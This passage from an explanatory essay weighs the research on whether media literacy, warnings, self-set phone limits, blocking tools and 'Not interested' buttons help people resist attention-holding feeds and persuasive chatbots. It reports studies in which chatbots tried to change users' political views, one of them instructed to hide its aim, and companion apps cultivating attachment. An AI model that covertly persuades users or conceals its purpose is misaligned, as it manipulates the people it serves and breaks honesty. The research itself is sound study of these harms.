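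The combination is worrying because growing attachment would normally suggest that people were getting more out of the conversations. It resembles the two-selves model, in which the pull of the next item can grow while its value falls. Attachment was also strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot rather than the most relationship-seeking one, so a company that removed the most cloying behaviour might make its product more appealing.

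*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which users of Replika, a companion app, imagined losing various things. They expected to mourn a pet most and their AI companion second, ahead of a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. The survey did not compare this with losing a human friend.

### Better than whom, at what, and against what defence

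Whether AI outperforms people depends on which people it is compared with. Current chatbots are more persuasive than debating champions in typed conversations with strangers. But a campaign deciding how to spend its money would compare a chatbot with an advertisement, and the evidence favours the chatbot much less in that comparison.

For feeds, the natural comparison is with an editor or a television scheduler, and none of these experiments tested one. The experiments with chronological feeds show only that engagement ranking holds people better than ranking by date, and a skilled human editor might also do better than ranking by date. Much of the software's advantage may come from preparing a separate selection for each of a billion people, which no editor could do.

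Performance also varies widely within what looks like one task. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a trial with 2,012 participants in which 22% to 61% chose a sponsored book, depending on the version of the test, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Saying that "AI persuades people" therefore means little without specifying the design. For holding attention, the missing experiment would have people say goodbye to a human or a chatbot, each of which tries to keep them, and measure how long they stay.

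The defences available to people matter as much as the persuader's skill. Liu and colleagues had to ban web searches to keep their quiz fair, but the ban removed the easiest way to catch a false claim. Someone at home can look a claim up, ask a friend, or take time to think. Even in the quiz, people began to discount Claude's advice within ten questions.

Facts are little help against a feed, because it can hold Maria's attention without convincing her of anything. Her main defence is to leave, and infinite scroll, autoplay and a companion's plea all act at the moment she might do so. Yet participants in the goodbye experiment did leave. They could have stayed for ten more minutes, and the most effective message kept them for less than two.

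## Whether literacy helps people resist

The argument's last premise is that users and their culture cannot learn to resist these systems in time. The obvious reply is to teach people how to resist. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that New Jersey requires schools to teach media literacy from kindergarten and that Finland has long included it in its curriculum.

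Literacy involves three abilities. Maria may know that a video app makes money by holding her attention, recognise autoplay as a way of doing so when the next episode starts to load, and be able to turn the television off. People can have any one of these abilities without the next, so a lesson can improve Maria's knowledge without changing how much she watches.

### What people learned from advertising

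Advertising gives some reason for hope, because people can learn to recognise a sales tactic after seeing it many times. A traveller who sees "only 2 rooms left" on a booking website for the first time treats it as information about the hotel. By the hundredth time, she sees it mostly as the website's way of getting her to book.

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, explained how this learning works. They argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about those trying to persuade them. In their model, the target of a sales pitch has her own goals. Over time, she forms beliefs about what sellers want, which tactics they use, how those tactics affect the mind and whether they are fair. She uses these beliefs to decide how to respond. She may still buy the product, so coping with persuasion doesn't always mean refusing.

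This knowledge helps only if it comes to mind. The textbook chapter *Persuasion and attitude change* cites work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people's suspicions about a seller's motives depend on how easily such motives occur to them and on how much mental capacity they can spare. Maria has little to spare at midnight, so she may be less likely to suspect the platform's motives then.

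People learn to discount particular tactics. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which travel sites had used scarcity messages so heavily that consumers began to ignore them on other kinds of website too. But a tactic can still influence people who have learned to discount it. Almost anyone can recognise a campaign advertisement, yet in one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, such advertisements persuaded people about as well as Claude did.

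People can also learn about advertisements more easily than about a personalised feed. Everyone sees the same billboard, so people can joke about it and warn their children, which is harder with Maria's feed because only she sees it. The tactics may change as people learn. A program that tests 200 upgrade screens will drop the grandmother's photo once customers start ignoring it, and what those customers have learned will be out of date.

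This objection doesn't apply to every feature, though. Autoplay and infinite scroll work the same way for everyone and have changed little in ten years, so people have had time to learn about them. Some knowledge also stays true however often the tactics change, such as the knowledge that software chose every item in the feed because it predicted the viewer would keep watching.

### Spotting a trick and falling for it

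Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues tested whether people who can spot a dark pattern also feel able to resist it. In July 2020 they showed 406 British adults ten mock-ups of real interfaces, nine of which contained a dark pattern, for 10 to 40 seconds each. Participants described anything that might influence them. The researchers then explained the dark patterns and asked participants to rate, from −2 to 2, how likely each one was to influence them and how acceptable it was.

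Participants did fairly well at spotting the tricks, and 59% identified at least five of the nine. The table shows four of the designs.

| Design | Fully recognised it | Likely to influence me | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel page warning that few rooms are left | 84% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| Button that shames people for refusing | 71% | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| Autoplay | 49% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Site that makes people accept all its terms at once | 14% | 0.36 | −0.64 |

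The differences probably depend largely on what people lose by acting on what they know. Someone who understands the shaming button can refuse with one click and lose nothing. A traveller who distrusts the hotel page may still book, because someone else might really take the room. Someone who objects to the terms can't use the site without accepting them, however well she understands the trick.

Autoplay is the hardest case for the idea that literacy helps people resist. Participants who had just read an explanation of what might be manipulative about it still rated it the most likely of the nine to influence them. It was also the only one they found acceptable on average. One participant wrote of video streaming and booking accommodation, "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it".

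People who spotted more of the design tricks considered themselves slightly less likely to fall for them, but general awareness that design influences people made little difference. Both results rely on people's own predictions, which is a serious weakness. Someone who knows a lot about manipulation may report more influence because she notices more of it.

*All in one stroke?* (2021), a companion paper, suggests eliminating the patterns that users find unacceptable and perhaps only raising awareness of those they accept. Users would then have to deal with autoplay themselves, although they rated it the most influential pattern. *From Awareness to Action* (2023) treats awareness and action as separate problems, and proposes giving users tools to change an interface as well as information about it.

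### One video, from the quiz to the feed

The largest body of experiments on literacy concerns misinformation, and much of it tests "psychological inoculation", which is modelled on vaccination. Researchers warn people that someone may try to mislead them, show them a weak example of a manipulative technique and explain what is wrong with it.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on a technique such as scapegoating or emotionally manipulative language. In six experiments with 6,464 people, participants watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated made-up social media posts. The researchers also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and asked some viewers a single question within 24 hours. The effect on YouTube was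 small. If 50% of people who had not seen a video answered correctly, about 54% or 55% of viewers did.

People scrolling a feed aren't told to look for manipulation, as they are in a quiz. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested the video about emotional language in a simulated feed. In four experiments with the video, 3,832 participants scrolled through some posts, watched the video or an unrelated one, and kept scrolling. The researchers recorded likes, shares and how long each person spent on each post.

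Readers can therefore trace the effects of the same video from recognition to behaviour. The table gives effects in standard deviations, except for the YouTube figure, which uses a similar scale for percentages.

| What researchers measured after the emotional-language video | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Recognising the technique in made-up posts | 0.49 |
| Telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones | 0.25 |
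| Saying which posts they would share | 0.21 |
| Answering one question on YouTube | 0.05 |
| Sharing fewer manipulative posts, in a feed about that technique only | 0.16 |
| Sharing fewer emotional posts, in a feed of real tweets | None detected |
| Spending less time on emotional or manipulative posts | Inconclusive |

The effect shrinks as the task gets closer to ordinary scrolling. Even in a feed of made-up posts, it disappeared when Wang and colleagues mixed in other manipulative techniques.

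Part of this could have an innocent explanation, because real tweets can be emotional without being manipulative, and a viewer who had fully understood the lesson might have good reason to keep reading them. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) tested 2,430 British participants on a simulated platform containing real misinformation, and found that inoculation reduced engagement with it. However, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation improved people's judgement but did not significantly change their intention to share misinformation.

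A trial on a real platform could settle more, but the main attempt was inconclusive. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 Twitter users with advertisements containing either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one, and found no meaningful change in what the users posted. However, only about 7.5% of these users could have seen a video, so even a large effect on viewers would have been hard to detect.

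### Better judgement or more suspicion

Some critics doubt that inoculation improves judgement even in a quiz. Suppose Maria reads ten true headlines and ten false ones. Before an inoculation lesson, she believes eight of the true ones and four of the false ones. Afterwards, she believes six of the true ones and two of the false ones. She falls for half as many falsehoods, but she has also stopped believing two true stories. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell true headlines from false ones and the general tendency to believe or disbelieve headlines. By its standard measure of that ability, her judgement hasn't improved. It would have improved if she had still believed eight true headlines but only two false ones.

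*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of two inoculation games in this way. Where the true and false items were comparable, players had become more suspicious of all news and no better at telling true from false. A second team collected new data and reached the same conclusion, according to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*.

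Researchers who develop inoculation then replied with a much larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. Its size makes it the better evidence, but some of the team had a stake in the answer, and most of the experiments still told participants to judge what they saw.

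The distinction also matters for attention. A lesson that made Maria distrust her whole feed might get her to bed earlier, but she would lose the astronomy channel along with the celebrity feud. To use the feed more as she would prefer on reflection, she has to be able to tell the two apart.

### How long a lesson lasts

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people in total. The effect of a text about the scientific consensus on climate change fell from 0.74 standard deviations at first to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The effect of an inoculation game fell from 0.78 to 0.24 in nine days, by which time it could have been due to chance.

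In one experiment, the emotional-language video kept 78% of its effect after 29 days, but Maertens and colleagues conclude from all their video experiments that the effect can lose statistical significance within two weeks. Other researchers have seen it fade within 48 hours. Testing people soon after a lesson seems to help them remember it, which may partly explain why these results differ. Memory was a better predictor than motivation of how long the protection lasted. A reminder of how the technique works also restored more of the effect than a reminder that misinformation is dangerous.

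Longer teaching works better. Amar and colleagues worked with the government of Bihar, one of India's poorest states, to run a course on health misinformation for teenagers. The course had four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between. They randomly assigned 583 villages, with about 13,500 pupils, to this course or to English lessons. At the end, pupils who took the misinformation course were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true from false information and deciding what to share. Four months later, the effect on telling true from false was still 0.26 standard deviations, and it was 0.31 for political news, which the course hadn't covered.

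This is the best evidence that a society can learn such skills, since the pupils applied the lesson to a new subject and their parents improved as well. But only one pupil in ten owned a phone, so most had no feed of their own to resist. The course taught them to judge claims, and it had no overall effect on whether they took action against misinformation.

Reviews of shorter courses find that such teaching usually helps. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* pooled 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and found a benefit overall. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis*, caution that these programmes do not always have the intended effect.

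### Warnings about persuasive chatbots

A warning just before a conversation avoids the problem of forgetting. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short notice that developers or users can "prompt" language models to persuade, and that such models may present information selectively. Across two experiments, the notice cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. It did not significantly reduce their trust in AI in general.

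Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave them no detectable extra protection. A general warning worked without describing the argument to come, which is encouraging if tactics keep changing.

The warning has to be about the right thing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot with different notices:

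| Notice | Change in attitude (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference because at least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they were talking to an AI. Yet the EU's AI Act has required this kind of disclosure since August 2026. The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including an order to hide its aim, so people may have been reacting partly to the secrecy. A campaign is unlikely to publish such an order unless a law requires it.

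Both studies measured attitudes straight after one conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notice, and Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues say this happens quickly with warnings in general. Halving persuasion is also not always a benefit, because some of the chatbot's arguments may be good. The notices address open persuasion, which is probably the right priority. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation shifted people's views about ten times as far as two months of hidden attempts.

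A minor result is the most revealing one for platforms that sell attention. People who had read the chatbot's instructions argued back more than people who had seen no notice, wrote slightly more messages (3.4 versus 3.0, not counting the compulsory ones) and spent longer in the conversation. The notice protected their opinions, but a ranking formula that rewards replies would score their conversations higher.

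### Learning what to ignore

Ordinary media literacy may have the same drawback. A reader who examines every dubious post carefully is less likely to believe it, but she has given it several minutes. Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens*, argue that schools should also teach pupils to choose what to ignore. They recommend three habits:

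- Self-nudging, or removing temptations from one's digital surroundings.
- Lateral reading, or leaving an unfamiliar source to see what others say about it instead of studying the source itself.
- Refusing to reward malicious people with attention.

Refusing to reply to an insult could also help other users, because each angry reply makes the ranking software more likely to show the insult to similar people. One person's silence makes almost no difference, but it might if many people did the same.

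Critical ignoring suits attention-holding feeds better than lessons on spotting falsehoods do, but the paper reviews strategies and does not test a course that teaches them. A good video is also harder to ignore than a troll, and when Maria spends a long evening watching clips, there may be no single clip she ought to skip.

*Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (2021) comes closest to a trial of literacy about attention itself. It reports two experiments with 2,733 American high school pupils. According to the University of Pittsburgh's Pittwire (2021), some read about endless scrolling and how refreshing a feed feels like playing a slot machine. The text presented cutting back as a way to defend their independence and push companies towards more humane products. These pupils were more motivated to control their social media use than pupils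 who read about the long-term benefits of doing so or read nothing. In the second experiment, they were still more aware of addictive design three months later.

However, people can become more motivated and aware without spending less time on a platform. Most of the other studies measured how people judge misleading content, and the few that recorded time did so only for single posts in a simulated feed or one short conversation. To test the effect directly, researchers could teach half of a group of users how ranking, autoplay and endless feeds work, record everyone's phone use for several months, and ask which sessions they regretted. Total hours would not be enough, since people might cut back only because the lesson made them feel guilty about time they had enjoyed.

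In the two-selves model, such a lesson could help the reflective self decide whether to open the app. The model assumes that users already know how far a visit will overrun, but many real users may not. Someone who learns that she usually watches fourteen videos when she plans to watch five can consider that before she starts, or set a limit in advance. Knowing this may not help her much once the impulsive self has taken over.

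### Who should do the work

Literacy has a moral advantage over most rules because it leaves the decision to the user. If Maria understands autoplay and likes it, she can keep it. She can also apply what she learns to apps that don't exist yet, whereas a law that lists autoplay and streaks may not cover whatever replaces them. Knowledge can also spread without further effort from the state, as it did from the pupils in Bihar to their parents.

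The objection to literacy is that it makes millions of users do work that one company could do for them. Maria has to notice every night that it is time to stop, while the company can change a default once. If a government teaches her about autoplay instead of regulating it, her failure to stop starts to look like her own fault, even though the company chose the design and profits from it.

Literacy may also be most helpful to the people who need it least. In the dark-pattern survey, people with no more than a high school education spotted 0.8 fewer of the nine tricks than those with vocational training or a bachelor's degree, and people over about 55 spotted fewer than those under 40. Amar and colleagues report that earlier short interventions in India worked only for urban, English-speaking internet users. But education made no consistent difference to how well the inoculation videos worked,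 and the Bihar course succeeded in villages where the short interventions would probably have failed. The gap seems to depend on how the lesson reaches people, and a compulsory class reaches pupils who would never look for advice online.

Literacy also need not weaken support for regulation. The participants who read the persuasive chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the pupils who learned about addictive design were more willing to use apps that monitor their time and to join a movement for humane technology.

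## Whether personal controls and limits work

Knowing how autoplay works doesn't stop the next episode from playing. People who want to stay on a platform can limit how much they use it or try to retrain its feed to show them something else. Researchers have tested usage limits on real people's phones, but most of the evidence on retraining a feed comes from fake accounts and mathematical models.

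### Payments and self-set limits

The best evidence on limits comes from the experiment the Hamilton Project described, which measured habit and self-control separately. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time, and they averaged 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

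The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. In a separate random draw, they gave some participants a tool that let them set a daily time limit for each app and closed the app when they reached it. Depending on the version, people could extend the limit immediately, after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. They could also change their limits, but only from the next day.

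| | Bonus | Self-set limits |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily use while in force | −56 minutes (39%) | −22 minutes (16%) |
| Later change | −19 minutes in the three weeks after payments ended, −12 in the next three | −19 minutes in the twelfth and last week |
| Time moved to other phone apps | None detected | About 12 minutes a day |
| Subjective well-being | +0.09 standard deviations | +0.04, possibly chance |

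Only 5.6% of participants dropped out after learning which group they were in, partly because the researchers had invited anyone with doubts to leave just before that point.

The bonus's lasting effect is evidence of habit, and people's use of the limits is evidence about their self-control. At some point, 89% of those with the tool had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still did in the final three weeks. Keeping strictly to those limits would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level, but the actual reduction was 22 minutes, mainly because people extended their limits.

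Allcott and colleagues combined the two results to estimate the total effect of self-control problems. About a third of the reduction in use under the bonus (19 of 56 minutes) carried over into the following three weeks. So if temptation adds 22 minutes a day now, it also adds about 7 minutes a day over the next three weeks, on top of the 22 that temptation adds in that period, and the extra use keeps building. Using their model, they estimate that the total eventually reaches 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This estimate assumes that the limits removed temptation completely, but people often extended their limits, so the true figure may well be higher.

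The experiment also measured something close to resistance as defined here, by asking people how much they would ideally have cut their phone use. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Those who said they used them too much wanted to cut back by 34% on average, or about 20% across all participants. The limits narrowed the gap between actual and ideal use by about 5 percentage points, roughly a quarter of it, and the bonus narrowed it by about 9.

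These results come from volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and they expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

### Why wanting a limit is revealing

If Maria always did what she thought best, a limit could only get in her way. She would stop after half an hour on most nights without one, and on the night a friend needed her she would want the app to stay open. A limit is useful to her only if she expects to stay on longer than she now wants to. John's *When Commitment Fails* explains that people who realise they will later want to depart from their plans are willing to pay for a commitment device, a way of binding themselves in advance. Participants in the Digital Addiction experiment gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for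 three weeks, although about 42% would give up nothing.

People can also sign up for a commitment by mistake. In an experiment with 1,248 people, described in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered contracts for going to the gym more often. Many people accepted, but their decisions partly reflected mistaken beliefs and uncertainty about what the contracts were worth to them. This is more of a concern for one-off offers than for the phone experiment, where people kept their limits for weeks and those who set tighter ones were also more likely to say they wanted to cut down.

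### A pause before opening an app

The app one sec uses a gentler method. When users try to open an app they have chosen to use less, it makes them wait briefly, shows them a message and lets them change their minds. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, they abandoned 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app. They also made fewer attempts over time, and after six weeks they were opening these apps 57% less often. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a dissertation that includes this study, also reports that users became more satisfied with how they used their phones.

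The 57% figure measures app openings, not time spent. Someone who opens Instagram half as often but stays twice as long each time spends the same total time on it. The participants had also chosen to install one sec, so they presumably wanted it to work. Two of the researchers had a stake in the result too. TIME identifies Frederik Riedel as the app's maker, and one sec's website describes the lead researcher, David Grüning, as part of its team.

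*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a randomised trial of a different app, Wellspent, which interrupts people when they pass a time limit they have set for themselves. Participants spent less time on the apps they found most problematic, but their scores for problematic social media use and for confidence in their own abilities did not significantly improve. The trial had only 70 participants and lasted three weeks, so it could have missed modest benefits. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* found no significant effect on screen time, but with 22 participants it was far too small to settle the question.

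A limit that is too generous can even increase use. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set themselves high limits tended to spend more time, perhaps because they treated the limit as an allowance. In the last experiment, though, people who had to choose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds spent less time than people with no limit. The tasks were very short, so the results are only a rough guide to how limits affect an evening on TikTok.

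### Blocking the internet on phones

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a much stricter tool in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*. They asked 467 American and Canadian iPhone users to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, leaving only calls and texts. People could still go online on a laptop or tablet. The researchers compared a group that started immediately with one that waited two weeks.

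Among people in the first group who completed the study, average screen time fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. Two weeks after the block ended, it had risen to 265 minutes, 49 below where it started. The waiting group's screen time barely changed until its own block began. The block also improved people's well-being, mental health and performance on a test of sustained attention. They reported spending more time seeing people, exercising and being outdoors.

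But most people didn't keep the block on. Of the 467 who agreed to it, 266 set it up and only 119 kept it active for at least 10 of the 14 days, even though 83% had said they were motivated to use their phones less. Their payment didn't depend on keeping the block, so the result is probably a reasonable guide to what willing people do without a financial incentive.

About a third of participants did not complete all three surveys. They had worse mental health and poorer attention at the start than those who did, so the results may not apply to people like them. Participants also knew the study was about phones and well-being, which could have influenced their answers but is less likely to have improved their attention test scores.

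The differences between the groups are better evidence that the block helped than the finding that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. For example, 75% of people with the block improved in well-being, compared with 47% of those still waiting. The 91% figure is weaker evidence because about half of the waiting group, which had not yet blocked anything, improved on each outcome. If the three outcomes varied independently, about 86% of that group would have improved on at least one.

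### Strict tools and the people who abandon them

A strict tool does more for the people who keep using it, but fewer people keep using it. A review cited in *Before You Scroll Again* found that strong lockouts worked better than notifications but often frustrated users. In *Digital addiction*, a policy paper on their earlier experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Users may delete a tool if they can't relax its limits when they need to, but a limit they can relax with one tap does little to restrain them.

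If Maria has to wait five minutes for more time on Instagram, she is deciding whether to watch later, not whether to keep watching the video in front of her. The temptation may pass during the wait, and she can still use the app afterward if she needs it. But Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, the tools built into most phones, usually let people override a limit immediately.

### What low take-up means

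Most large platforms and phones already offer time limits, but few people use them. One explanation is that people are content with how much they use their phones, as 42% of participants in the Digital Addiction experiment were. Others dislike the tools. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (Sarker, Dey and Mukta, 2025) surveyed 109 people and found that 19.3% were unwilling to use any limiting app because they found such apps annoying or did not want restrictions.

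However, people's stated interest in limits is a poor predictor of whether they will use good ones. Before the Digital Addiction experiment began, 34% of participants said they were "not at all" interested in limiting their apps, but only 11% of those who received the tool never set a limit that would have restricted their usual use. If the same share of the group with the tool was uninterested, at least two-thirds of those uninterested people must have set such a limit. Some may have done so to please the researchers, but an easy tool and a guided setup seem to have brought out unexpressed demand.

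People may also fail to use limits because they don't know they need them. Laibson (2018), an economist, points out that people unaware of their self-control problems would never choose to restrict their own choices unless they got something else in return. Participants without the bonus or the limits underestimated how much they would use the six apps over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just told them their recent use. The error is small on average, but someone who underestimates their use by much more would see little reason to set a limit.

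A company can't show that its users are content by pointing out that few of them have set a limit. To show that, it would have to offer a tool that works, make it easy to find, and see who still declines it.

### Teaching the feed with a button

A time limit doesn't change what Maria sees in the time she has left. Many platforms offer buttons meant to do that, such as "Not interested". In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested YouTube's buttons in 2022 with automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the American political right, and then tried one way of removing that topic from its recommendations.

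Clicking "Not interested" on recommended videos worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. No method significantly reduced the topic's recommendations beside videos, though watching the topic hadn't added many there. In a survey of 300 American users, 44% did not know the button existed. Those who knew about it often used it, and rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5.

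Liu, Wu and Resnick describe a less encouraging earlier study by Mozilla, in which real users generally found YouTube's controls ineffective and said that getting results took sustained effort. The two studies need not conflict, because automated accounts do exactly what researchers tell them to, while a person may click "Not interested" on one video and then watch three others like it.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this sort of mixed behaviour on TikTok. They trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account so that they could treat copies with the same history differently. Some copies skipped everything on the topic for the next 200 videos. Others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not interested".

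Using the button and skipping videos both reduced how much of the topic appeared in the feed, and the button usually worked better. This counts in TikTok's favour, because the accounts that used the button had also watched the videos, and the software gave their requests considerable weight against that viewing as long as the requests continued. But the button appears only when users press and hold on a video or open the "Share" menu, which is an odd place for it.

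The effect often didn't last once accounts stopped objecting to the topic and started watching it again. The topic then dominated many of their feeds, though less often for sports betting than for cooking or fitness. This resembles the "rabbit hole" in the European Commission's case against TikTok. It may be reasonable for the software to treat renewed watching of cooking videos as a change of mind. But a night of watching betting videos is more likely to be a lapse for someone trying to stop gambling, so the software would do better to keep applying her earlier request.

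### What it costs to train a feed

A user can also train the software by refusing what she doesn't want. Shirali models the user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, much like the model of moreish content. The reflective self decides whether to accept each recommendation, and if it accepts, the impulsive self decides how long to stay. The software learns from what she accepts and prioritizes whatever holds her longest.

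Take Shirali's example of the distracting singer, and suppose that Maria, at work, values a calm song at 5 and one of the singer's at 3. The software plays the singer, who keeps her listening for longer. If Maria refuses the first song, she gets nothing from that turn, but the software then switches to calm music. Over N turns, giving in is worth 3N to her and refusing is worth 5(N − 1). Refusing is better if

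N > 5/(5 − 3) = 2.5

so it pays off if she looks at least three turns ahead. In plain words, the cost is the enjoyment she gives up now, and she succeeds only if she cares enough about later recommendations to pay it. If the singer's songs were worth 4.5 to her, she would have to look more than ten turns ahead, although she would also lose less by giving in.

This example favours Maria, because one refusal is enough to change what the software recommends. If it took ten, she would need more than 25 turns to end up better off. It is also harder for her if most other users want the singer, since the software's first estimate of her tastes is based on theirs. Users who coordinate their behaviour may have more influence.

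A button helps, even if clicking it is a slight nuisance, because it lets Maria tell the software what she wants without turning down every song she would enjoy. If the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does, and the nuisance of a click is set at 0.2, the threshold in Shirali's model falls from 2.5 turns to 1.85.

However, Maria has to resist her impulse as she feels it. In the model, she decides about every recommendation, but autoplay removes many of those decisions. The model also assumes she knows how much she will enjoy each item, and someone with that much foresight and restraint needs less help than most people.

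Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who want to protect their opinions rather than improve their feeds. Whenever one of them notices that her views have moved too far from where they started, she clicks on fewer recommendations. She might go from clicking on 80% of them to 40%, then 20%. Eventually the recommendations hardly influence her directly, though her friends can still pass on what they have seen.

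The policy makes her miss things she would have enjoyed, so it makes sense only if keeping her opinions matters enough to her. She also has to notice the change, which is difficult when it is slow. In the model, any lasting change of opinion is a loss, so the policy would protect her from good arguments as well as from a bad feed.

### Who benefits least

Limits do little for people who already use their phones about as much as they want. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to phone use for 22% of their participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

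In the experiment, the combined improvement in reported addiction, well-being and satisfaction with phone use was two to three times as large for people who had scored above the median for addiction, or for wanting to cut down, as for everyone else. Heavy users who know they have a problem may benefit a lot. People who don't recognise the problem or can't keep a tool running are the most likely to miss out. The participants who left the blocking trial had poorer mental health and attention, and may have been among them.

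Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may have little desire for limits because they may not yet have a settled view of how much social media is good for them. Their experiment included only adults, although those under 30 responded much like the rest. A parent can set a limit instead, but that enforces the parent's preference. It helps a fifteen-year-old resist the platform only if she would agree with the limit after thinking it over calmly, and many would not.

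### Whether platforms have reason to build controls that work

A company that sells advertising has some reason to offer a good "Not interested" button, because people have more reason to return to a feed without unwanted videos. It has less reason to make the button prominent if people keep watching the videos they say they don't want. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh reach the same conclusion in their model, where a platform that earns money from clicks prefers users who accept whatever it recommends.

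Effective time limits are even less attractive to a single platform acting alone. In the Digital Addiction experiment, about half of the time people saved by using limits went to other apps on their phones. A company that helped its users stop would therefore lose some of their attention to competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to act first. A company might still gain if a reliable limit kept users who would otherwise delete its app, but nobody has shown that this happens often enough to make up for the lost time.

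Independent developers don't have this conflict, and people's willingness to pay suggests a market for their tools. But these developers depend on phone makers. Allcott and colleagues had to leave iPhone users out of their experiment because Apple's system did not allow an outside app to do what theirs did.

In their policy paper, Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require platforms and phone makers to offer better limits, prompt people to consider them, or turn on default limits that users can change. Regular prompts would also help with the off switch in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, since users wouldn't have to look for it. A default limit would go further by reaching people who don't know they have a problem. They would still have the final choice, provided they could change the limit without too much trouble, though it should be a little harder than dismissing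 a notification.

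## What collective action and lawsuits have changed

Maria's friends arrange their Saturdays on Instagram, so if she quits the app by herself, she misses the plans. If the whole group quit, they would make the plans somewhere else. How hard it is to resist a platform therefore depends partly on what other people do, and a daily limit on her phone can't change that.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

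Economists usually measure what a product is worth to someone while taking everyone else's use of it as given. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this method gives the wrong result when a popular product makes life worse for people who don't use it. They ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, whose answers had financial consequences. The students gained from both platforms by the usual measure, but lost once the researchers counted the harm of being a non-user. Some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist.

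Both results can be true of the same person. Suppose these made-up figures are what each situation is worth to Maria, in pounds a month:

| | Maria uses the app | Maria doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All her friends use it | 10 | −20 |
| Nobody uses it | – | 15 |

She would have to be paid £30 to leave alone, because leaving takes her from 10 to −20. But she would pay up to £5 for everyone to leave, because that takes her from 10 to 15. A company that looked only at the £30 would conclude that she loves the app, when two-thirds of that money would compensate her for the misery of being the only person not on it.

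This weakens the argument that people must value a platform because they keep coming back, but it is weaker evidence that the platform harms them. College students probably lose more by missing out than a fifty-year-old who uses Facebook to talk about gardening. Students also know what it is like to be without an app for a while, but few have lived on a campus where nobody has it, and paying them for careful answers can't give them that experience.

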